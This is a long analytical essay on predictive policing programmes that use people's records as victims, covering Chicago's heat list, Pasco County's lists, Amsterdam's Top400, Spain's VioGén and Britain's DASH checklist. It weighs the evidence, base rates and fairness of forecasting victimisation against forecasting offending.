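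They also considered whether the list had provoked more shootings. They thought this unlikely, partly because the extra police contact did not explain the arrests. But they knew the date of the shooting for only five of the nine listed people whom police arrested. The matched group had five arrests for shootings. With numbers this small, the effect could have disappeared if detectives had decided a few cases differently.

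The police could have improved the model and still prevented few deaths. RAND's *Pitfalls of Predictive Policing* (2016) calculated what would happen if the list became twice as accurate and the police had a programme that prevented 30 per cent of the killings of people on it. The list would then include six future homicide victims a year instead of three, and the programme would save fewer than two of them.

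Because an arrest does not show that the police have caught the right person, *Patrolling the Future*, an undergraduate thesis at Duke University (Jiao, 2020), used court records to see how arrests ended. It compared people living just inside the Austin police district with people living just outside it, all within a mile of the boundary and all with an earlier arrest for a violent, drug or weapons offence. Those inside the district were 8.7 percentage points more likely to be arrested again and found not guilty of every charge, about 2.07 times the usual rate. People with earlier drug arrests accounted for most of the difference. Arrests that led to a guilty verdict showed no statistically significant change.

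Jiao attributes the extra acquittals to the list, but some other difference in how officers policed the district seems a likelier cause of most of them. Jiao had no names from the list and so counted everyone with a relevant arrest as eligible. At least 3,476 of these people lived inside the district, so the estimated effect amounts to about 300 extra people arrested and acquitted. The police had listed only 426 people in all of Chicago, and commanders on the other side of the boundary had the list too. Austin was unusual for its visits, but West had made only about two dozen when the extra acquittals began. The half-mile comparison, which should have involved the most similar people, was inconclusive.

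### What happened to Robert McDaniel

One of the people West visited in July 2013 was Robert McDaniel, who was 22. He had one misdemeanour conviction, and arrests on suspicion of gambling, drug possession and domestic battery. Gorner thought McDaniel was probably on the list because somebody had killed a childhood friend who had once been arrested with him over marijuana. West told McDaniel that she knew about his friend, and that he could be killed too if he did not change his ways. The police therefore used a forecast that he might become a victim to warn him about his own behaviour.

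McDaniel told Gorner that the neighbours had noticed the visit, and he worried that they would take him for an informant. He was also thinking of accepting the offer of help, because he had a young daughter and another child on the way.

He gave The Verge a much darker account in 2020. After the visit, he said, police kept appearing at the shop where he worked. They found a small amount of marijuana in its safe and charged him with possession. His friends stopped speaking to him. He agreed to appear in a documentary about predictive policing, hoping to clear his name, but the film crew made people more suspicious. Later, a group of men from the neighbourhood asked whether he was a snitch. Within a day or two, someone shot him in the knee from a car. At the hospital, he said, a person connected to the gunman told him many people did not believe his story. In August 2020, nine months after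 the programme ended, gunmen ambushed him in an alley near his home and shot him again.

McDaniel believes the list caused the violence it was meant to prevent. The best evidence is that he described the danger in 2013, long before anyone shot him, so he did not invent the explanation afterwards. A surveillance video also shows the second attack.

But he is the only source for the gunmen's motive. The Verge could not confirm the details of the first shooting from police records because he did not remember the date, which the department requires before it will release a report. If people did attack him because they thought he was an informant, the newspaper interview and the documentary may have contributed as well as the visit. He also lived in a dangerous area and had already lost a close friend to gun violence. If the model was right about his risk, someone might have shot him even if West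 had never visited.

His account makes it plausible that a visit can endanger the person it is meant to protect, but it cannot show how often this happens. The RAND evaluation found no rise in shootings of listed people. That is only slightly reassuring, because few of them had received a visit and the evaluation's one-year follow-up probably ended before the first attack on McDaniel.

Police can also do harm by not visiting someone. Jacobi Herring, a 21-year-old from the South Chicago neighbourhood, was on the same list in 2013. A man once arrested with him had been killed that March, and Herring himself had been shot in 2008. His uncle said Herring had never shot anyone but had to be around people who did. In August a gunman killed him as he walked home from a party. The police had not yet visited anyone outside Austin. Nobody can know whether a visit would have saved him, but victimisation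 forecasts are meant to help people like him.

### Offenders or potential victims?

Andrew Papachristos, the Yale sociologist whose research inspired the first model, later distanced himself from how the police used it. According to the Cato Institute's *More data more problems*, his own work identified potential victims and did not try to predict who would shoot. In a 2016 commentary quoted by Posadas, he argued that the department had to decide whether to treat the people on its list "as offenders or as potential victims". He thought such data held more promise for public health than for policing.

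The choice determines what the police are trying to achieve. If the people on a list are potential victims, success means that they stay alive, and there is no reason to charge them more harshly. If they are suspected offenders, the police need evidence of what each has done, and a friend's death is not evidence of that. Papachristos also pointed out that it is much easier to put someone on such a list than to take them off.

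One objection to classifying each person as either a likely victim or a likely offender is that many people are both, so a city that did this would often be wrong. The department took roughly this position in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). It explained that visitors told a man he was at very high risk of being shot, or of shooting someone and spending his life in prison. They also told him that his community needed him and wanted to support him, and that social services could help. That message is consistent, and for some people it would be true.

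The department also told its critics that RAND had studied only the first few months of the programme and had not evaluated the model itself. It claimed that version 5 was more than three times as accurate as the version RAND had seen, and that no version had used race, gender or neighbourhood. RAND's evaluation did cover an early pilot. But the Office of Inspector General later found that neither the department nor RAND had ever evaluated versions 2 to 5, so the claim about accuracy had no independent support.

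Johnson also denied that police used the list to target people for arrest, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. His denial is hard to reconcile with the prosecution programme's criteria, or with the New York Times' report that scores had repeatedly guided large-scale round-ups. It also fits poorly with his statement to ABC7 Chicago that police were sending people on the list a message that "their violent behavior will not be tolerated". Someone whom the model had flagged because he had been shot was being warned about violence that another person had committed.

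Papachristos's choice is too simple for classifying people, because the same man may be at risk of both shooting someone and being shot. But it works well as a test of what the police do to people, because each action needs a reason. The chance that a man will be shot is a reason to offer him a flat in another part of the city, but not to seek a longer sentence for him. Officers who had only a score combining the two risks could not apply this test.

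The department took some steps to fix the problem. Saunders and colleagues reported that a newer version showed officers a person's risk factors alongside the score so they could choose a suitable response, and a later federal grant was meant to help separate victims from offenders. In 2020, the Office of Inspector General still recommended that any future programme consider whether a score meant someone was likely to be a victim, an offender or both.

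Karen Sheley of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that people on the list had no way to challenge their inclusion, as reported in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot*. Papachristos asked the police to publish how people got onto the list and what happened to them afterwards, as Bryan reported in *CPD's 'Heat List' Should Be More Transparent, Police Researcher Says*. He said nobody could know what was working without that information.

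The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, shortly after its federal funding ended. When it told the Inspector General of its decision that August, it had not yet received the algorithm from the university and so could not have run the model on its own. The department continued the home visits but chose whom to visit in other ways, and the people it visited could still face harsher charges.

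## How does having been a victim come to count as a sign of future offending?

In Chicago, being shot raised a man's score on a list that commanders could also use to select people for tougher prosecution. The model's builders could say they were predicting victims as well as shooters. Officials in Florida, Britain and the Netherlands have made or tested forecasts of offending alone, but they too have used records of harm people had suffered, often as children.

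People who suffered abuse, neglect or violence at home commit more crime later, on average, than people who did not. Police and child-welfare agencies already hold records of that harm, and analysts can use those records to look for future offenders years before any arrest.

Suppose an analyst fits a logistic regression in which a record of abuse has a weight of 0.69, which doubles the predicted odds of offending. Two girls in the same class have the same marks and friends and no police record, and the model puts each girl's risk at 4 per cent. Then a social worker records that one girl's father beats her, and her predicted risk rises to 7.7 per cent. If the cut-off is 5 per cent, she goes on the list and her classmate does not, only because of something her father did.

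### Why a real correlation is wrong about most victims

In an invented county of 10,000 children, 1,000 have a record of abuse. These children are twice as likely as the others to commit a serious violent crime by age 25.

| | Record of abuse | No record of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Will commit a serious violent crime | 40 (4%) | 180 (2%) |
| Will not | 960 | 8,820 |

An agency that treated every abused child as a future violent offender would be wrong 24 times out of 25. It would also miss the 180 future offenders, out of 220, who have no record of abuse.

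People can easily overestimate how well childhood abuse predicts violent offending if they start from offenders and look back. Suppose a researcher interviews all 220 offenders and finds that half of them had a record of abuse. Watching abused children because of that finding would mean watching 1,000 children, of whom 110 would become violent offenders. A prediction that all of them would offend would be wrong in 89 per cent of cases, even though they ran nine times the risk of other children.

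Combining abuse with other predictors improves predictions of offending, but often by less than it seems to, because abuse can cause the others. A girl whose father beats her may sleep badly, miss school and fail maths. A checklist would count the beating, the absences and the grade as three separate warnings. A regression can adjust its weights for the overlap.

Record-keeping may also exaggerate the correlation, as it can with the victim–offender overlap, because officials see more of families who depend on public housing and benefits than of richer families.

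### Pasco County's two lists

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept one list of "prolific offenders" and another of schoolchildren it considered at risk. It used the offender list to choose whom to visit repeatedly at night, along with their families. It used child-welfare records to compile the school list.

| | At-risk schoolchildren | Prolific offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Data | School, child-welfare and sheriff's records | Criminal histories and social networks |
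| Who was on it | 420 students in late 2020 | Adults and teenagers |
| What deputies did | Offered help and gathered information | Visited homes repeatedly, wrote citations and made arrests |
| What changed | School officers were to lose access to student data in 2021 | The office began phasing the list out in 2023 and settled a lawsuit in 2024 |

The Tampa Bay Times revealed the school list in November 2020. According to the office's intelligence manual, the list identified children who could "fall into a life of crime". Analysts combined the schools' data on grades, attendance and behaviour with a state database of child-welfare cases and the sheriff's own files, which included custody disputes and curfew violations. The state allowed police to use its database to investigate child abuse and find missing children.

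The system rated each child in 16 categories, from "on track" to "critical". A single D on a report card was enough for an "at risk" rating, as was suffering abuse or neglect or witnessing violence at home. The schools had more than 30,000 students, so getting onto the list of 420 presumably required more than one such rating. The office did not tell the children or their parents.

The office presented the list to reporters partly as a forecast of victimisation, but in its manual as a forecast of offending. It told reporters that the list was meant to help deputies in schools offer mentoring and resources, such as fishing trips and clothes for children in need, and that it identified students at risk of victimisation, truancy, self-harm and substance abuse. The manual did not mention those risks, and in five places it described looking for likely criminals. The office could not produce any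 document that told deputies to read the list differently.

Some children may well have received useful help, but the manual also encouraged deputies to use their relationships with students to find "the seeds of criminal activity". One deputy's performance review praised him for filing nearly two dozen reports on interviews with at-risk children. In the summer of 2011, school deputies had made hundreds of visits to the homes of such children, where they offered support but also asked about local crimes and arrested children who had broken probation or curfew orders. A child who told a friendly deputy about trouble at home could not know whether the deputy was offering support, gathering information about crime or enforcing a court order.

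The office defended its method with a 2015 study, which found that young people who had experienced several childhood traumas were more likely to become serious violent criminals. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose work the manual cites, told the Times that the associations were "extremely weak" and that using them to make predictions about individuals contradicted the science. He expected the method to flag many children, most of whom would never get into serious trouble. The study is compatible with Kennedy's objection because a group can be at higher risk than other people even if nearly all its members stay out of trouble.

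The offender list led to the lawsuit. Robert Jones said in FOX 13 News' *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program* that deputies visited his home hundreds of times between May 2015 and May 2016. They arrested his teenage son 16 times and Jones six times, once over long grass. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) reports that in 2022 a spokeswoman for the sheriff defended the programme as a way to connect past offenders with resources and said it had reduced crime and victimisation.

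Internal documents that came out in the lawsuit describe different aims. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) quotes an email in which a deputy said the aim was to make people on the list "move away or go to prison". In a performance review, a second deputy listed his part in getting people evicted from 13 addresses as his most significant achievement, and his supervisor praised him for it.

Jones and three other residents had sued in March 2021. A judge dismissed their claim of unequal treatment a year later, but the rest of the case continued until December 2024, when the sheriff settled just before trial. Wilson reports that the sheriff admitted the visits had violated the plaintiffs' rights under three amendments to the US Constitution. Deputies had gone beyond the ordinary permission to knock on a door, interfered with family relationships, and restricted people's liberty without due process.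 The sheriff agreed never to revive the programme, and the plaintiffs received $105,000, according to 101.5 The Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

These admissions do not cover the school list, so the settlement left open whether police may treat a child's history of abuse as a sign of future crime. In April 2021, the US Department of Education began investigating the sharing of student data, according to The Oracle's *Pasco County schools must protect minors from profiling and privacy violations*. The following month, the Times reported that deputies in schools would lose access to the data.

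### Victims' data in Britain's homicide project

In January 2023 Britain's Ministry of Justice began a study of whether data science could improve predictions of who will kill. It first called the study the Homicide Prediction Project, then "sharing data to improve risk assessment". The civil liberties group Statewatch obtained internal documents and published its findings in 2025.

According to Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*, Greater Manchester Police shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including suspects, victims, witnesses, missing people and people whose safety concerned the police. The Ministry of Justice also expected "significant predictive power" from "health markers", which covered mental health, addiction, self-harm, suicide, vulnerability and disability. Many of these entries would have begun as warnings that someone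 needed protection.

The Ministry of Justice had described the project more narrowly in *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), its reply to questions about the work. It said that the study covered only people with at least one conviction before 2015 and a full probation risk assessment, and that the ministry had acquired police data only for them. This contradicts Statewatch's account if the victims in the data had no convictions, but both accounts could be true if the victims were convicted people whom police had also recorded as victims.

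Even on the ministry's account, having been a victim could affect a person's predicted risk. Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data* reports that the data-sharing agreement listed the age at which someone first appeared as a victim. If the model associated becoming a victim at a young age with a higher risk of killing, a convicted burglar could get a higher score because somebody had assaulted him when he was nine. But homicide is so rare that almost nobody with that history would go on to kill.

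The ministry also said that the work was only for research and would not assess individuals, and that it had no plans to give predictions to police for operational use. Statewatch points out that the documents refer to "future operationalisation". These statements can both be true, since officials can use a pilot that affects nobody to decide what to build next. The ministry wanted to know, among other things, whether predicting serious violence required local police data as well as its own. If it did, officials would have a reason to add local police data to the scores they already use for people with convictions.

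The ministry expected to finish the project by the end of 2024. That October, it said that the project's status had not changed enough to justify a new answer, and that nobody had reviewed the project internally. *Police.AI*, a 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, still said only that the ministry had reportedly begun the work, and did not mention any results or operational use.

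### Amsterdam's Top400

Amsterdam used victims' records in a programme that was already running. In 2016 the city added a list, the Top400, to its programme for 600 serious offenders. The list covered people from the age of 12 into their early twenties who had not committed such serious crimes but who officials feared might do so. PILP's *Top400* (2022), a critical study by a Dutch public-interest law project, draws on more than 4,000 pages of city and police documents.

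Under the criteria in force in 2021, a person could qualify for the list if they had been arrested in the past five years on suspicion of a crime such as robbery, burglary or serious assault, and also met three of seven "care criteria". These included frequent absence from school, at least three changes of primary school, and involvement in a domestic violence incident "as a victim, witness or suspect".

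Suppose police arrest two boys for the same street robbery. Both have missed a lot of school and changed primary school three times, but only one has seen his father hit his mother. He therefore meets three criteria, enough to qualify by this route, while the other boy meets only two. The violence may even explain all three, if his mother had to keep moving him to get away from his father.

*Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, includes being a victim or witness of domestic violence among the grounds for adding a child to the list. But the Dutch justice minister told parliament that people who were only victims or witnesses had never entered the programme, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2022). The 2021 criteria support the minister, because every route onto the list required an arrest. Among children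 whom police had arrested, however, a record as a victim could decide who went on the list.

Listed children stayed in the programme for at least two years. A coordinator, called a director, planned how the city, police, schools and care agencies would deal with each child. Children could get help with school, debts or work, and psychiatric treatment, including for trauma. Schools had to report absences, and "street coaches" could watch a child and report back. One director noted that police constantly asked a boy for identification when he walked down the street. New police records could extend a child's time on the list, so this extra attention could keep him there.

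Families had no formal right to appeal against a child's inclusion. They could ask the city to delete the child's data and object if it refused, but by December 2022 no such objection had succeeded.

The programme's unfilled places created another risk for victims. In 2019 the list held 222 people, although the city had planned for 400. Council members had already asked whether officials could broaden the criteria. Staff now suggested giving the spare places to vulnerable young people, including victims of extortion, bullying or sexual exploitation. Those young people might have welcomed help, but they would have received it through a programme set up to prevent crime. The mayor said that filling the list was never the aim.

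In July 2016 the city also selected 125 young people with ProKid Plus, a police algorithm. According to PILP, the tool estimated the risk that someone aged 12 to 18 would commit at least one robbery. It used incidents in which the person was a suspect or that happened at their home address, and information about co-offenders. A mother's call to the police about her husband could therefore count towards the scores of all her teenage children. An internal briefing told staff not to mention ProKid or the likelihood of offending when they spoke to parents.

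The minister answered that everyone selected with ProKid Plus also had to have been arrested at least once, and that staff checked each case by hand. The city used the tool only once, and stopped because families found the weighting of risk factors hard to follow. Still, a scientific study had found convincing evidence that the tool could predict offending. That supports the ranking, but doesn't show that putting a child on the list did any good. PILP knew of no independent evaluation of the Top400 in 2022.

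Bits of Freedom and its partners later threatened to sue. In negotiations, the city agreed to end covert observation by street coaches and to limit what schools shared, but the mayor rejected a full settlement and denied that the city had acted unlawfully. The campaigners then decided not to go to court because the changes and the algorithm's temporary use had weakened their case. The Dutch government's algorithm register now lists the programme as Safe Alternative.

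### The case for starting early

Dutch officials started with records like these partly because the research behind ProKid 12-, an earlier police tool for children under 12, indicated that persistent offending usually begins at a young age and that a child's home circumstances affect the risk. Police often meet children at risk when they respond to violence at home. They cannot prosecute a child under 12, but they can tell someone that the child may need help. If they waited for a first arrest, somebody else might already have been hurt, and the child might have lived with violence for years.

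ProKid 12- sorted children into red, orange, yellow and white categories, using police reports about the children and their addresses. Police then checked the children in the first three categories and referred some of them to the youth care agency. *Pilots ProKid Signaleringsinstrument 12- geëvalueerd* (Abraham, Buysse and colleagues, 2011) examined the results from four regions over three months in 2010.

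| Result | Children |
|---|---|
| Flagged red, orange or yellow | 2,444 |
| Flagged through errors or irrelevant incidents | 902 |
| Already referred to, or involved with, youth care | 566 |
| Still waiting for a check | 295 |
| Referred through ProKid | 681 |
| Of those referred, new to care services and in need of help (estimate) | 115 to 202 |

Only about 5 to 8 per cent of the flagged children were both new to care services and in need of help. That could still be 460 to 808 children a year in the four regions, a substantial benefit if the help was good. In about a quarter of the cases where children needed help, the authorities then investigated possible abuse or the need for child protection, so some of the children may have been in danger themselves.

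The evaluation gives much less support to the colour categories. Technical faults affected the tool in all four regions, and agencies handled red, orange and yellow cases the same way. Abraham and colleagues also found no firm evidence that the tool identified children early enough for lighter help to suffice. They had planned to check whether referred children later reappeared in police records, but delays to the pilot left too little time. The results suggest that police records can help identify children who need help, but they do not show that the help prevented crime.

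Police phased out ProKid 12- in 2019. At the end of 2022 they were developing a successor for people under 23 but had not decided whether to use it.

*Minor protection or major injustice* objects that ProKid framed children as potential perpetrators even when police had registered them as victims of violence. Officials could avoid this by using the same records to predict further harm to the child. *Assessing the predictive validity* (2022) tested a related forecast on the police records of 68,229 Dutch victims and found that earlier contacts as a victim, suspect or witness were all associated with a higher risk of becoming a victim again. Such a forecast would let officials act just as early without labelling an abused child a likely criminal. But it might overlook an aggressive child who is safe at home, so officials who also want to protect that child's classmates would still have a reason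 to predict offending.

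## What changes when protecting a victim means predicting a known abuser?

Dutch officials could choose whether to use a child's records to forecast that he would do harm or suffer it. Police who deal with domestic abuse do not have that choice. When a woman reports that her husband has beaten her, they know who is likely to hurt her next, so a forecast about her is also a forecast about him:

P(she suffers an attack by him) = P(he attacks her).

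The danger to the man with ten rivals was spread among all of them, but here the whole risk comes from one named person.

Spain scores gender violence cases with a system called VioGén. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* describes the system as assessing the risk that a victim will suffer a new assault by estimating "the probability of violent recidivism". The same score can therefore be described as a forecast about the victim or about the abuser. The choice can matter because European law prohibits some forecasts of offending but permits forecasts of victimisation under conditions.

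Ranking abusers by risk can still put a different case first than ranking victims by risk. Suppose one man has a 10 per cent chance of attacking each of two former partners, and another has a 15 per cent chance of attacking his only one. If the first man's two risks are independent, he has a 19 per cent chance of attacking at least one of the women. Police looking for the most dangerous man would start with him, even though the woman in most danger is the other man's former partner.

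Because the two forecasts are linked, facts about the victim can also raise the abuser's score. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, reports in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) on research which found that threats of suicide multiplied the odds of a case ending in homicide by about eight, and an addiction on the woman's part by about five. Her addiction may be a good reason to offer her more protection, but it is a poor reason to restrict her husband, since it is not something he has done.

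### How VioGén works

Spain launched the VioGén risk-assessment system in 2007 and uses it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports abuse, officers fill in a form about the violence, the man, the woman and any children. The version that Eticas audited had 35 indicators, each marked present or absent. The system adds up the weights of those present and converts the total into a risk level. In an earlier version, a total of 21.8 meant low risk and 22 meant medium risk, on a scale that ran to 77. Its developers had set the weights by following 3,907 women who reported abuse in late 2015 to see which suffered further violence by the following April.

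The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) sets the current rules, which took effect in June 2025. Officers must check the woman's account against other sources where they can, and assess her risk before she leaves the station. They then have up to 72 hours to finalise the assessment. After that, they must reassess the case by a deadline that depends on its risk level. The ministry's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025) reports the number of cases at each level.

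| Risk level | Active cases, 31 October 2025 | Share | Time until next assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,006 | 85% | 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | 14,753 | 14% | 30 days |
| High | 988 | 0.9% | 7 days |
| Extreme | 23 | 0.02% | 72 hours |

Every level brings compulsory police measures, some to protect the woman and some to control the man. Under the previous rules, these became more intensive at each level from low to extreme, according to the Spanish Ministry of Equality. A fifth level below low, "not appreciated", gave a woman the same help as anyone else who reported a crime, a review every three months, and protection only if she needed it. The 2025 rules abolished that level, partly because some women assigned to it had later suffered serious assaults. The new version also has more indicators and recalibrated algorithms, according to the Ministerio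 de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). It does not use machine learning.

Officers may raise the risk level that the system calculates but never lower it, which makes sense if missing a dangerous man is the worse mistake. Eticas cites a 2014 figure that officers left 95 per cent of scores unchanged. They may have deferred to the system, or they may usually have agreed with it.

Eticas also found that the developers had chosen the cut-offs partly to match the resources available for protection. It concluded that the system assigns only as many "extreme" scores as the police have the resources to handle. That conclusion is too strong, at least for the current system, because its cut-offs do not change as new cases come in. A "low" score may still partly reflect how many officers Spain had when the developers set the cut-offs.

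The answers on the form may be unreliable too. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the process. It found them through a survivors' foundation, so they may not be typical. More than 80 per cent described problems with the questionnaire. One had an anxiety attack while answering and went to hospital. Another thought the score set the distance in a restraining order. About a third had never learned their risk level. The 2025 rules require officers to tell each woman her level and the main reasons for it.

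### Women who scored low and later died

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint from the New York Times, reported that since 2007, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) links the new version of VioGén to questions about how well the system worked. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a mother who wanted to change her locks to live in peace with her children. Her former partner allegedly let himself in with his key, and she died in a fire at the flat. Medium is a higher risk level than about 85 per cent of active cases now have, though the word sounds dismissive.

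Deaths like these show how serious a mistake can be, but they cannot show how accurate the forecasts are. Suppose police assess 100,000 women, and protection halves the risk for every woman rated above "low".

| | Low score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Risk of homicide without protection | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Deaths without protection | 8 | 10 |
| Deaths with protection | 8 | 5 |

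The system correctly identified a group with five times the risk, and the police saved five women, although nobody can identify them. But eight of the 13 women who died had a low score, so a reporter who looked only at the deaths might conclude that the system was worse than guessing.

Eticas had data only on deaths. It examined 126 women whose partners killed them between 2009 and 2019 after an earlier police report, and counted the 71 who had no protection order as false negatives. But judges decide on those orders, so the figure reflects the courts' decisions as well as the algorithm's, as Eticas acknowledges. Eticas also concluded that women without children got lower risk scores, but its data show only that a smaller share of them had protection orders, 6 of 21 compared with 48 of 100 mothers. With so few women, the difference could be due to chance.

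A proper test would follow all the women police assessed for a fixed period and compare the rates of further violence at each risk level, allowing for the protection the women received. Surveys or hospital records would help, because a woman whom the police have already disappointed may not report the next assault. The ministry has published some of the necessary data. According to The Star, about 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk reported further harm. The rate was higher in the higher-risk group, as it should be, but 14 per cent is high for a level called "low".

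Improving the form would not help women whom the police never assess. In the areas that Eticas studied, 73 per cent of the women killed by partners had never reported the man.

Homicide is also much harder to predict than another assault. VioGén's developers report that their homicide scale flags 84 per cent of the women who are later killed and 40 per cent of the others, with a precision of 19 per cent. Those figures imply that about one woman in ten in their sample was killed. In the first half of 2021, Spain had 70,723 police reports of partner violence and 21 killings, a rate of about 0.03 per cent. At that base rate, the same scale would have a precision of about 0.06 per cent, or one killing for every 1,600 women flagged. VioGén gives its homicide warning only in cases already at medium risk or above, which should raise the precision, but not to anywhere near 19 per cent.

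### Britain's checklist

Many British police forces use a checklist called DASH, which stands for Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour-Based Violence. An officer ticks "yes", "no" or "don't know" for each question and then grades the risk as standard, medium or high. Unlike in Spain, the grade depends on the officer's judgement.

In *Dashing Hopes?* (2019), Turner, Medina and Brown tested the predictions and found that they performed poorly. Most of the individual questions predicted further abuse weakly or not at all. Today's Family Lawyer's *Dash assessment failures* cites a report from Manchester in which 88 per cent of cases of repeated violence were graded standard or medium. How bad that figure is depends on how many cases got those grades overall. If officers gave them to 88 per cent of all cases, the grades were useless. If they gave them to 98 per cent, the 2 per cent graded high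 accounted for 12 per cent of the repeated violence, six times their share of all cases.

In 2021, Grogger and colleagues compared DASH with machine learning. Models trained on the checklist answers did better than the officers' grades, and models trained on criminal histories from the previous two years did better still. Adding the DASH answers to those histories barely improved the predictions. If this holds elsewhere, police could predict repeated abuse from records they already have, before anyone interviews the victim. But a man whom nobody has reported before would appear low-risk in those records, even if his wife is afraid of him.

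Defenders of DASH blame its failures on the way police use it. One told The Star (*Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool*, 2025) that the form had saved many lives and that the problem was "police officers' values and behaviours". The same article describes a watchdog's report on one murder, which questioned the form but also found that the officer who assessed the victim was inexperienced and had no proper supervision. A checklist that works only for experienced specialists may still be useful to them, but it is a poor choice for the officers who answer emergency calls.

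By August 2025 the minister responsible, Jess Phillips, was saying that DASH "doesn't work", as The Week's *Dash* reports. Refuge (2025), a charity for victims that uses DASH routinely, supported a review. But no single tool has replaced it. The NPCC's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools*, a statement by Britain's police chiefs, mentions DASH, a tool called DARA and unnamed alternatives. The charity SafeLives ran workshops on the wider system for the government, but its *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* stresses that this was not a review or rewrite of the form. In December 2025 the government promised to review police risk assessments and to improve officers' training by 2029, but its action plan, the Home Office's *Freedom from violence and abuse volume 2* (2025), did not name a successor to DASH.

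### When she does not want the police

A woman may not want this protection. Spanish police assess her risk even if she makes no complaint. If she clearly and repeatedly refuses protection, they can stop monitoring her case, provided the risk is low or medium and no court measures are in force. They must first try to find out why she is refusing, and they must inform the judge and the prosecutor. At high or extreme risk, her refusal is not enough to end the monitoring.

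The Spanish rules call these "resistant cases". They attribute a woman's refusal to fear, mixed feelings or dependence on the man's money, and warn officers about an "illusion of control", in which she overestimates her ability to manage him. This is probably true of many women. Yet one of the warning signs the developers weighted most heavily was the woman's own belief that the man might badly hurt or kill her. The rules therefore treat her fear as evidence but may treat her confidence as an illusion. This is partly justified, because underestimating the danger is the more harmful mistake, but it leaves a woman who knows her husband well with little chance of being believed when she says she is safe.

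A victim may have good reasons to avoid the police. Mothers told Eticas they feared that if they reported the father, he would see the children without them there. A woman living in Spain illegally also risks immigration proceedings, because officers must pass on her status. Any proceedings pause during the criminal case but can resume if the court does not confirm the abuse. Britain's action plan would require police to get a victim's consent before sharing her information with immigration enforcement. Such a rule removes one of her reasons for refusing police involvement, which respects her choice more than overriding her refusal would.

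If the victim's refusal is free and informed, the police need a reason to act other than her safety. They can arrest the abuser for an assault he has already committed, or act to protect the children or his next partner. But he may blame her for whatever they do, so her view of how he will react should count even when the police are acting to protect someone else.

### From protecting her to pursuing him

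Police who have a forecast of the likely attacker can start with him instead of waiting for the victim to call. Spanish police already give special attention to "persistent aggressors", who include men whom other women have previously reported. In the more serious cases, officers may tell a woman that the man already appears in VioGén, but may not give her details. They must disregard earlier cases that ended in acquittal. They also tell the man that they are monitoring his case, and may reassess the risk to other women who have reported him. The legal scholar Dolores Morondo Taramundi argues that VioGén's place in Spanish law involves different logics of preventing violence and protecting victims.

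Britain is going further with a Home Office plan to tackle violence against women and girls (VAWG). Jacques (2024), in *Top perpetrators of VAWG targeted under new national strategy*, reported in September that the planned tools would identify the most dangerous abusers from police data and help build risk profiles of both perpetrators and victims. Police would use the profiles to disrupt perpetrators' behaviour and make victims safer.

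The model for this approach is V100, a Metropolitan Police programme to find and pursue the 100 men who pose the greatest danger to women in London. The action plan promises to expand such programmes and compares the treatment of the most dangerous men to that of terrorists. It does not explain how the police score the men, how many have convictions, or how a man could challenge his place on a list.

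Andy Marsh, the head of the College of Policing, has proposed using prediction to find the 1,000 most dangerous men in England and Wales. In Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*, he points out that such men often move from one woman to another and are hard to convict. Their movement between relationships is a good reason to look at a man's whole record instead of a single relationship. But the difficulty of convicting them should worry anyone who cares about the presumption of innocence. Victims may be too frightened to testify, but the evidence in some cases may also be weak, and the police can't tell from a high score which explanation applies.

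The government published its police reform white paper, *From local to national*, on 26 January 2026. The Domestic Abuse Commissioner's *Government publishes police reform white paper* (2026) welcomed its measures on vetting and training officers and did not mention predictive lists. The clearest commitment is still in the action plan, which the Home Office updated in February. The plan promises wider use of programmes like V100 but sets no target of 1,000 men.

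Researchers are still testing how well such tools could work. The College of Policing's *Testing the use of advanced data analytics on large-scale police data* describes a project that began in July 2026 with the Cheshire and Merseyside forces. Language models will read thousands of incident reports to predict which men will do the most harm, and the researchers will measure how often the models are wrong. The researchers will also look for wording that signals whether an officer believed the victim. If one officer writes that a woman "claims" her husband hit her and another writes that he hit her, a model might learn to treat the first man as less dangerous. The project is due to end in July 2027, but the action plan already includes a commitment to expand such tools between 2026 and 2029.

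### What each of them can claim

When police know who the likely attacker is, they can often choose who will bear the burden of preventing an attack. Suppose they could move a woman and her two children to a refuge in another town, or ask a court to order her husband to stay away from the house, and that she would be equally safe either way. If she moved, she might lose her job and the children might have to leave their school, whereas the order would force him out of his home. If he has beaten her, it is fairer for him to leave.

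This makes a forecast of offending easier to defend than in most of the earlier cases. The police suspect the man because a particular woman has said that he attacked her, not because he resembles other offenders or because someone shot his friend. The objection that he deserves to be judged by his own conduct is therefore much weaker, if her report is true and the score depends mainly on what he did.

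But he may have no conviction, and the score can't be used to establish whether her report is true, because it is an estimate of further violence based on the assumption that the reported violence happened. The VioGén rules call him the "aggressor" from the start, although a final acquittal is grounds for removing the case. Britain is introducing protection orders that can restrict men who are outside the criminal justice system, and is changing the law so that a court can make a stalking order when it acquits someone. A man can at least answer the allegations before a judge makes such an order, but if police put him on a secret list, he may never know about them.

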